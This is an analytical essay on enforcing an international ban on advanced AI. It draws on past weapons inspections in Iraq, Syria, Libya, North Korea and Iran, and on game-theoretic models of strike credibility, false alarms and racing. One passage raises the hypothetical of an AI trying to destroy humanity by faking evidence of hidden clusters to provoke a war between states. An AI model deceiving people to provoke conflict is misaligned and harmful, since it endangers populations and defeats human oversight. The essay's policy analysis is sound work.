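Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government cannot threaten to sabotage a project it has not detected, and it may need inspections to detect one. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but MIRI compares this to blackmail. A ban offers a better solution, because governments can see when a state refuses an inspection. They could impose sanctions for the refusal without knowing what the site contained.

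Once inspectors are inside, they could make deterrence safer. If they reported that a large data centre was being used only to answer customers' questions, a nervous rival would have less reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually have an AI do this check and report only its verdict.

The same visits would give a rival a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman warn that inspections can help an enemy attack, and that danger is greater under MAIM, which asks states to leave their data centres unfortified.

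Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation might still strengthen each other, since sabotage could allow more time to negotiate. But they warn that too much hostility could undermine cooperation, and they do not know whether deterrence is advisable. An attack on a declared data centre would be especially damaging, because the host would suspect the inspectors of supplying the plans and would have good reason to expel them.

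## What threats of force did to past inspections

A government threatened with attack unless it admits inspectors has nothing to gain by admitting them if it expects to be attacked anyway. The promise to spare a state that complies is called assurance, and *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) argues that governments neglect it. By various counts, American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, despite the country's military power. Published US national security strategies contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances.

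Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. When a government makes its threat more believable, people often have less faith in its promise to hold back if the other side complies. If the United States sends an army to a country's border, the leaders there will believe it can invade, but they may also conclude that it will invade whatever they do.

Leaders may expect to be punished even if they comply with a threat. The threatening state may punish them over other demands. One of its allies may attack, or its legislature may keep sanctions in place. Complying may also reveal past violations that bring new punishment. This last fear matters most for inspections, because a threat can get inspectors into a site, but officials will tell them the truth only if they think honesty is safer than lying.

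### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would continue until it did, and a refusal could end the ceasefire. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, found a much larger nuclear programme than American intelligence had expected. Baker notes that Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite earlier inspections, and that this persuaded governments to strengthen nuclear safeguards. By 1998 UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

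The threat of force got inspectors into Iraq, but officials kept lying to them. In the summer of 1991, Saddam Hussein ordered the secret destruction of Iraq's remaining banned weapons. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, Iraq did not keep the documents that could have proved the destruction. Officials declared only what they thought the inspectors already knew. That September, they tried to stop an inspection team from taking documents about nuclear weapons from a site.

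Iraq became more open only after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had helped to run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995 and described them to inspectors. Iraqi officials then moved boxes of hidden records to Kamil's chicken farm, so that they could blame him for hiding them, and hinted that inspectors should look there. They also admitted that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. Western governments took these admissions as evidence that Iraq was hiding even more, though the CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had genuinely been trying to come clean. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that both new revelations and continued denial made an end to sanctions less likely.

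American policy gave Saddam little reason to cooperate. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. A threat of air strikes made it resume cooperation in November, but only for a month. The inspectors left on 16 December, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, and no UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years.

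### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In November 2002, with American forces gathering nearby, the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and Iraq let inspectors back in. Over the next four months UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no banned arsenal, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres and had many of them destroyed. The IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

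Saddam let inspectors in under the threat of force even though he had little reason to expect that complying would spare him, and Pauly accepts that the assurance dilemma cannot explain why he did. But letting them in could not prevent the war. President George W. Bush had said publicly in April 2002 that Saddam had to go, and said privately in March 2003 that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left the country. An Iraqi official told Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, that nothing either of them did would stop the war.

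The military build-up also created pressure to attack. The Pentagon told the White House that the troops could not stay ready through the hot summer. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, argued that a government has to follow through on its threats. For a threat to work, though, the government must also hold back if the target complies.

Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons in 1991. A state that trained a forbidden AI model and then deleted it would find it even harder to prove the deletion, because a deleted model leaves no wreckage and someone could have kept a copy. A treaty should therefore require states to call in inspectors before destroying any evidence.

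### Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government. Within weeks, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the end of October, inspectors from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

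Air strikes probably could not have achieved what the threat did, since bombing a chemical store may spread poison and leave other stores untouched. But Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW found traces of undeclared chemicals, and Syria repeatedly amended the declaration. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 further sites linked to chemical weapons.

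The United States kept its assurance for as long as Syria appeared to be complying with the agreement. It did not carry out the strikes it had threatened in 2013, but it attacked an airbase in 2017, after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and bombed chemical sites in 2018.

### Libya, 2003 to 2011

Britain and the United States did more to reassure Libya. Secret talks began in spring 2003, around the time of the invasion of Iraq. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, at first denied having banned weapons. In October, American and British agents intercepted a German-owned ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. They kept the seizure secret and showed the evidence privately to Libya's intelligence chief. Within two weeks, Libya let in a technical team.

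Libyan officials were still evasive about the nuclear programme during that visit. In November the Americans gave them a recording of a Libyan official discussing centrifuges with the Pakistani supplier A. Q. Khan. During a second visit in December, Libya admitted its nuclear ambitions and surrendered designs for a warhead. It announced on 19 December that it would disarm.

The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with persuading Libya to give up its weapons. The war did frighten Qaddafi, but Pauly's chronology suggests that fear alone was not enough. When news came on 14 December that American troops had captured Saddam, Qaddafi tried to postpone the deal, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had to phone to reassure him. Inspectors learned most of the truth about Libya's weapons, but Qaddafi hid some chemical shells, which the government that replaced him later declared.

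Libya got diplomatic relations and relief from sanctions in return, and in 2006 Britain promised in writing not to use force against it. In 2011, as Qaddafi tried to crush an uprising, NATO countries including Britain and the United States bombed Libyan forces to protect civilians. Rebels killed Qaddafi that October. Accounts by American officials indicate they hardly discussed how the intervention would affect other governments they wanted to disarm.

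Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme and later lost power to an uprising with NATO air support. NATO did not attack over Libya's weapons, but a government considering disarmament would see only that he disarmed and was then overthrown. Iran still signed a nuclear agreement in 2015, however, so American promises had not lost all credibility.

### North Korea

The IAEA carried out six inspections in North Korea between May 1992 and February 1993 and found signs that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1994 the United States considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The crisis ended with an agreement that October, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA supervision in exchange for fuel oil and two power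 reactors.

Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years but could not search the rest of the country. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the fuel deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It let inspectors back in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009.

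North Korea could expel the inspectors because its artillery could hit Seoul, which made an American attack very risky. Its government also said in April 2003 that Iraq had shown that disarmament through inspections leads to war.

### Iran, 2015 to 2026

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then exceeded the limits and, from 2021, reduced inspectors' access.

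On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board of governors found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The whole stockpile would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the agency could no longer say how large the stockpile was or where it was.

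The attack also stopped inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June, and the visit was due the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In November 2026 the inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. After an agreement in Cairo in September 2025, inspectors returned to many undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the same day the IAEA's board again demanded information about Iran's uranium. In December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that new inspections of the bombed sites would "complete the enemy's operations", as Tawfeeq (2025) reported in *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines*.

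On 26 February 2026, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A memorandum in June set out principles for ending the war. Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said the visits would happen only after a final agreement, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

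Iran says the United States broke the memorandum within three weeks. The two countries were exchanging strikes again by 9 September, when the board reported Iran to the Security Council. Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that, in a television interview that autumn, Trump described the choice as whether to make a deal or "finish them off".

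In November 2026 the IAEA still had access only to the Bushehr power plant and was urging Iran to take "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran, China and Russia jointly demanded an end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks before verification could resume, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Tehran makes condemnation of the attacks a condition for resuming inspections* (in Arabic).

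In a joint statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States reply that Iran may not suspend its obligations and that no technical or safety problem now keeps inspectors out. Their argument is strong for the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks left undamaged. But Iran has been attacked twice during negotiations, so its demand for guarantees is more than an excuse.

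The bombing may well have delayed an Iranian weapon. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged facilities. But inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, which Iran would need most if it decided to build a bomb. Bombing a data centre could similarly cause inspectors to lose track of the remaining chips if the host responded by hiding them.

### Access, truth and safety

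| Case | Did the threat gain access? | Did access reveal the truth? | Did compliance protect the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Yes, despite obstruction | Much of it, especially after a defection | No. Sanctions continued after Iraq disarmed |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Yes | Largely, but Washington did not accept it | No. The United States invaded |
| Syria, 2013–14 | Yes | Only in part | Yes, until Syria used sarin again |
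| Libya, 2003–11 | Yes, combined with reassurance | Mostly | For about seven years |
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Only to known plants | Only in part | It avoided attack but never got the reactors |
| Iran, 2025–26 | No. Attacks reduced access | No | Unclear, since the IAEA had found Iran in breach |

A threat of force is most useful to inspectors as long as it isn't carried out. Past threats usually got inspectors in, at least for a while, but bombing drove them out. Inspectors left Iraq before the attacks of 1998 and 2003 and stopped work in Iran when the wars of 2025 and 2026 began.

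These cases are an imperfect guide to a ban between the United States and China. Most of the targets were far weaker than the countries threatening them and had no nuclear weapons. China could retaliate, so it would find an American threat to attack its data centres less credible than Iraq found American threats. But it might find American assurances more credible, because breaking them would be very risky for the United States. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* attributes the credibility of assurances to power and a reputation for restraint. Pauly thinks American strength is one reason weak countries distrust American promises.

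The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer match because both sides had nuclear weapons. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, argues that the American promise not to invade Cuba mattered more than the secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Pauly acknowledges that this is a minority view. Even after the deal, inspectors never entered Cuba, because Fidel Castro refused the UN inspection that the Soviet Union had accepted. The United States instead watched from the air and at sea as Soviet ships took the missiles home.

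The record also leaves out threats that deterred governments before any public confrontation. Suppose 100 governments want a banned weapon. Fear of punishment stops 80 of them before they start, and five of the other 20 give in after a public threat. Historians would see 20 confrontations and a success rate of 25%, although threats had stopped 85 governments. Historians can also overcount successes, because a government that never wanted the weapon can look like one that a threat deterred. And states consent to most nuclear inspections without any threat of attack.

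### Protecting states that comply

A ban should specify in advance what evidence would prove each offence. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that the agency had never shown that Iran diverted nuclear material. Western governments answered that Iran owed inspectors access anyway. Both claims can be true, because blocking inspectors and diverting nuclear material are separate offences.

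An AI treaty could likewise impose one penalty for blocking inspectors and a heavier one for forbidden training. The first penalty would end as soon as the inspectors got in. Pauly recommends separating penalties this way because a state that meets one demand then gets some relief, even if it hasn't met the others. A cheating government might block inspectors because the penalty is smaller, so that penalty should rise quickly for as long as the refusal lasts.

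An independent technical body should also report before anyone uses force, and governments should then have to wait. In March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, but the invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later. In 2025 Israel attacked Iran a day after the IAEA board's finding. Iran accused the agency of helping the attackers, and Grossi "vigorously" rejected the claim (Massoud 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). Even if the accusation is false, a government that expects bombs to follow an unfavourable report has a reason to keep inspectors out. The treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not solve this problem, since it lets a single member attack before the council has judged the evidence.

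Graduated penalties protect a state only if the countries able to attack it respect them. According to the UK government (2026), the IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for 15 months to give Iran more time. Israel and the United States bombed Iran twice during those months. Countries enforcing an AI ban could not wait that long either, because in Gan's model they would have at most 12 months to respond to a breakout. The early steps would have to take days or weeks. Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify, as the MIRI draft requires, would be a good first step because it is easy to reverse.

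The treaty could also offer a short amnesty for past violations, so that a state that declared its hidden chips by a fixed date would not be punished for having hidden them. Iraq's admissions in 1995, by contrast, brought it no relief and made other governments more suspicious. Inspectors who already had evidence could show some of it to the host in private, as the Americans and British did with Libya. They should withhold the rest, because a host that knew everything they had found could confess to only that.

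## How fear of extinction changes whether a threat is believed

A government that threatened to bomb a data centre in the United States or China would seem to be bluffing, because the attack could start a nuclear war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) use the war in Ukraine to show how much the stakes matter. The United States could not believably threaten Russia with nuclear weapons over the invasion, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. A nuclear threat against an army invading the United States would be easier to believe, because Americans would then have enough at stake to take that risk.

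The credibility of a threat over AI depends on whether the threatening state's leaders believe a rival's project could end their state or kill their population. This belief, called existential fear, makes some threats easier to believe and others harder.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that countries that joined should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if an outsider built one, even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky expects that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If he is right, leaving the data centre alone is more dangerous than attacking it.

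Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered two days later that the attack would be conventional and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

He imagined that Russia was building a large AI cluster, and that Britain, the United States and China believed such a cluster could annihilate humanity. He argued that the three would attack it even if they were certain of nuclear retaliation. In his view, the worst outcome would be for Russia to expect them to back down and for them to attack anyway, so they should announce well in advance what they believed and what they would do. He added that this would be just as important if they were wrong about the danger, because Russia would need to predict their actions, which would depend on what they believed.

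Yudkowsky blames both world wars on a lack of such clarity, but the Second World War is a poor example. An announcement helps only if the other side believes it, and Hitler invaded Poland even though Britain had publicly guaranteed its independence in March 1939.

He concedes that most treaties bind only their members and that an alliance that promised to attack outsiders would be extraordinary. He cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. A commenter on a copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* approves of the strike but objects that it was illegal and that no treaty had authorized it. The commenter adds that governments never agreed to bomb every suspected reactor, although many experts expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did.

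Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows that a frightened government may attack even when doing so is illegal. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the strike is weak evidence that anyone would attack a country that did. Iraq also later built a much larger secret nuclear programme, which inspectors found after the Gulf War. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as another precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons either.

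### Is it a bluff?

Critics of the article replied that nuclear blackmail does not work. If China threatened to bomb American AI data centres unless the United States closed its AI companies within six months, American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect further ultimatums if they gave in. They might speed up their AI work and move it somewhere bombs could not reach. When the six months ended, China would have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI might well have grown.

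The objection is strong when one rival makes a sudden demand of another. It is weaker under a ban, because the target would have agreed to the limits and the threatening country would be following them too. By giving in, the target would be keeping its promise, and it would not invite unrelated demands. A nuclear power that had never joined the ban would still be in the position of the United States in the example.

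Critics also pointed out that a nuclear war could destroy the attacker's country within a day, while a forbidden AI project might take months or years to do any harm, if it did any. A leader would therefore do better to make the threat and not carry it out. Nuclear powers have bluffed before. Russia's nuclear threats since 2022, for example, have not stopped Western countries from arming Ukraine.

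Defenders reply that a leader who truly believes superintelligence would cause extinction compares war with extinction rather than with peace. Nuclear war would leave survivors, probably including the leaders who sheltered from it, while Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone. A conventional strike also might not lead to nuclear war.

Fear of extinction makes a threat to attack less likely to be a bluff, but only when the leader making it is nearly certain of the danger. A leader who thought the danger uncertain and distant would have good reason to try sanctions or cut off the project's chip supply first. Even a convinced leader would want to wait for better evidence if there was time. The threat is therefore most believable late in the response window, when little time remains to check the evidence.

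### Extinction or domination?

Fear of extinction and fear of domination by a rival that controls its AI are both existential, but they support different threats.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, Katzke and Futerman reason, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, since superintelligence might disable their nuclear forces. They might risk a limited attack on the project with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that neither side would escalate. The paper cites a war game in which countries that were losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict.

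They argue that a country could race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see the project or thought they might win. A country complying with a ban has no project of its own, so it cannot expect to win. If it discovered a rival's breakout, its threat to attack would be easier to believe than the same threat in an open race.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI could easily disarm a nuclear power. American nuclear weapons are spread among missiles, bombers and submarines, and they are not networked. Seawater also limits how far a submarine's noise carries. If its weapons survived, a country that lost the AI race could still protect its own territory but would lose much of its influence abroad. Few would believe that it would risk nuclear war to keep that influence.

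However, leaders may fear being disarmed even if their weapons are safe, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this mistaken fear could make them quick to attack in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib list other dangerous things leaders might do, such as letting more people order a launch, automating the decision, or threatening to explode a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter.

Fear of domination can also lead a government to accept a risk of extinction. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, because doing so halves the risk of disaster. If it feared only extinction, it would prefer its own project to China's only if it thought its own was safer.

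### The threat to resume racing

In Gan's model of a pause, a country that discovers a breakout responds by restarting its own AI programme. It will do so only if

(1 − p₂) × c × Z > extra development cost + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

where p₁ is the chance of catastrophe if one country advances and p₂ is the chance if both do. Z is the value of controlling the future, c is the share of control that the country would win back by racing, and Y is the value of survival apart from any control.

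With Gan's baseline values, a country that races after the other cheats wins back half of a prize worth 4. It has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Racing costs 0.6 more than continuing to pause, and it raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of another 0.2. Because the gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, a cheat should expect the other country to restart.

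A more frightened country might not restart its own AI development in response to cheating. If it put the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race above about 53%, and the other values stayed the same, restarting would do it more harm than good. A cheat who knew this could ignore the threat of retaliation. Better monitoring would not help, because nobody would act on what the monitors found.

The threat to restart also fails if a government values survival more highly than Gan assumes. At the baseline risks, it fails once the value placed on survival (Y) exceeds 3, so a government that valued survival and control equally would not restart. Fear of domination has the opposite effect. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, a government would restart unless it put the risk above 72%.

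Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat to restart is not believable at first, but it becomes so after 6.1 months because both countries continue their safety research during the pause, which makes a race less dangerous. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

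Fear of extinction therefore gives governments a stronger reason to agree to a ban while making this way of enforcing it less believable.

### The threat to disable a project

A government too frightened to race might still attack. It gains by striking a suspected site if

r × s × q × L > K + e × W

The letters stand for judgements that its leaders would have to make:

- r is the probability, given their evidence, that the site really contains a forbidden project.
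- s is the probability that a strike would stop the project.
- q is the probability that the project would otherwise cause a catastrophe.
- L is the loss from that catastrophe.
- K is the cost of the strike itself.
- e is the probability that the strike would escalate into a major war.
- W is the loss from that war.

The left side is the average loss that a strike would prevent, and the right side is the average loss it would cause. The table below shows how strong the evidence (r) would have to be, using illustrative values of 100 for L, 2 for K and 60 for W.

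| Chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes (q) | s = 0.7, e = 0.2 | Strike works half as often (s = 0.35) | Escalation is likelier (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 44% | 51% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 91% |
| 10% | Unattainable | Unattainable | Unattainable |

A leader who put the danger at 10% would not strike even with proof that the project existed. With the values in the second column, no evidence is enough for a strike unless the leader puts the danger above 20%. The more a government fears catastrophe, the less evidence it needs to strike and the more believable its threat to strike becomes. Its threat to race becomes less believable as that fear grows.

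In the top row, a leader who feared domination and thought it half as bad as extinction would need evidence of 44% instead of 22%. Secrecy also makes a strike less attractive, because s would be low if a project had many sites and the attacker knew of only a few.

Yudkowsky's imagined attack on Russia is a much harder case because retaliation is certain. With e at 1 and q at 90%, the allies would need to be 98% sure that the cluster was what they thought. If they put the danger at 50%, they would not attack at all. Yudkowsky would probably consider extinction far more than twice as bad as a nuclear war, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. With L at 1,000, being 10% sure about the cluster would be enough even if retaliation was certain.

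The formula leaves out the risk that doing nothing could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether an AI race or a system of deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. If war were likely anyway, a strike would add less danger than the formula implies, and leaders would attack on weaker evidence.

### False alarms

Evidence of a secret project will often be ambiguous. Suppose that 2% of states are cheating, and that monitors raise an alarm over 95% of the cheats but also over 5% of the honest states. In 1,000 checks, they would identify 19 of the 20 cheats and wrongly accuse 49 of the 980 honest states, so only 28% of the alarms would be correct.

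That would be enough for the most frightened government in the table, which needs only 22%, although its target would probably be innocent. If it attacked after all 68 alarms, it would hit 49 innocent states and start about 14 major wars. A government that put the danger at 50% would need 40%, so it would not attack.

If a second, independent check were as accurate as the first, another alarm would raise the probability from 28% to 88%, while a clean result would lower it to 2%. The sources must be truly independent because someone could plant evidence. Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal warned that an AI trying to destroy humanity could provoke a war by faking signs of hidden clusters, and a third country that wanted two rivals to fight could do the same.

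The host's response to an inspection request is also evidence of whether it is cheating. In an earlier illustration, nine in ten cheats refused to admit inspectors, but only one in ten honest states did. After an alarm, a refusal would raise the probability of cheating from 28% to 78%, which is enough for even the government that puts the danger at 50%. Agreeing would lower it to 4% before any inspection took place. An honest host that knew this would have a strong reason to let inspectors in. If cheats learned to agree too and hide the project somewhere else, agreement would be weaker evidence of honesty.

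Fear of extinction supports the argument that threats can secure inspection, but too much fear would undermine it. If the chance of escalation was 20%, a government with L at 1,000 and q at 90% would strike once it put the probability of a violation at about 2%. The host could admit inspectors, bring that probability down to 4% and still expect an attack. It would then have no more reason to cooperate than Iraq had in 2003. A threat can secure inspection only if inspectors could find enough evidence of compliance to bring the probability below the level at which the threatening government would strike.

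### When shared danger does not stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear of extinction may not restrain anyone. In its model, two countries are close to deploying a powerful AI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If the AI is unsafe, both countries suffer the same loss, D. When the winner takes everything, their choices are worth

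deploying first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. A country does better by deploying first whenever V is greater than I / π, however large D is. But it does better than it would if nobody deployed only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π) × D) / π. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because countries there race towards an outcome that is worse for them on average than having no AI.

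For example, suppose I is 1, D is 100 and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Each country would race for any prize worth more than 2, although only a prize worth more than 102 would justify the danger. If D were 1,000, each country would still race for any prize worth more than 2, but only a prize worth more than 1,002 would justify the danger. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the disaster.

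Fear can even speed up the race. If each country thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to protect the world. The paper calls this incentive the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to D times the difference in safety. If a country thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, the premium is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. The paper therefore predicts that a serious AI accident would not stop a race unless governments responded by changing the incentives, and that the accident might make each government hurry.

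These results assume that the rival will deploy its AI whatever anyone else does. If a country could stop the rival by an attack or an enforceable ban, acting would prevent the catastrophe, and D would no longer cancel out. The loss from catastrophe remains in the strike formula for the same reason. Fear of catastrophe could therefore make a threat to disable a project believable even if that fear does nothing to slow a race.

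In the model, verification would help while both countries were far from deployment, because each could see that it had time to be careful. Near deployment it could do harm, because a country that learned its rival was almost ready might rush out an unsafe AI of its own. Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation, but in the example with D at 100, the winner would have to promise the loser about 49.5% of it. A country with a decisive advantage might not keep such a promise.

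### Who is afraid?

If both governments fear extinction, they have little need for threats, because they are in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country would then do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries that understood the danger would hardly need enforcement.

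That is too optimistic for a ban lasting decades, because each frightened government would also be ready to attack on weak evidence. But each could take into account that a frightened rival is less likely to cheat. If fear of extinction reduced the rate of cheating from 2% to 0.2%, the chance that the alarm in the earlier example was correct would fall from 28% to less than 4%. Even the most frightened government in the table would then wait rather than attack. A government that can convince its rivals that it is afraid is therefore safer from a mistaken attack.

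In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show how countries' choices to race or pause depend on the harm they expect. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and compare the harm from losing control of the AI with the benefit of winning safely. If the expected harm is small enough, both countries race. If it is very large, both pause whatever the other does. In between, both may be willing to pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake it. The follower may keep racing even when both countries expect the same harm, because being ahead lets only the leader be careful. A country that keeps racing may therefore also fear losing control of the AI.

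Threats matter most when only one side fears extinction. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that a reckless government might build superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that it would hold back if the United States, China, Russia and other powers all promised to treat the attempt as a threat to their own lives. This is plausible for a small country facing all of them, but much less so if the unconvinced country is the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

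A government that is unconvinced of the danger can still be deterred, but it must believe that the government making the threat really fears extinction. That may be difficult. Leaders who think the danger is exaggerated may assume that foreign leaders privately agree. They would also suspect a rival's motives for demanding a ban, with Beijing seeing an American demand as an attempt to preserve the American lead and Washington seeing a Chinese demand as an attempt to end it. Both governments would remember that the United States justified invading Iraq by citing weapons that did not exist.

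If neither government fears extinction, neither has much reason to sign a ban or to use force to protect it. They might still threaten each other's projects because they fear domination, as the supporters of MAIM expect. President Trump's public remarks suggest that the American government does not currently fear extinction. Roussel and colleagues point to rising public concern, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. Public concern may eventually change a government's policy, but a rival judging a threat would look at the leaders who could carry it out.

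### How could a government show that its fear is real?

Speeches about extinction are weak evidence that a government fears it, because a government that only wanted an advantage would make the same speeches. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is afraid. If 95% of frightened governments and 80% of pretenders would give such a speech, hearing one raises the rival's estimate to only 34%. Seeing the government close its own leading AI projects would raise the estimate from 30% to 87%, if 80% of frightened governments but only 5% of pretenders would do that.

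The most convincing acts are those that a government only pretending to fear extinction would be reluctant to take. A government could close its military projects along with its commercial ones, destroy some of its best chips in front of foreign inspectors, or open its own sites before asking to see anyone else's. Yudkowsky, who refused to exempt militaries from a ban, wrote that if the United States acted first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. A government that demanded a ban but exempted its own secret laboratories would show that it was seeking one.

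Such acts are also risky, since a country that closes its projects alone may fall behind a rival that is not afraid. The country could instead close them in stages, taking each step only after the rival had matched the last one. Small steps are weaker evidence of fear, because a country that is only pretending to be afraid could take them too, but a long series of them would eventually require a large sacrifice.

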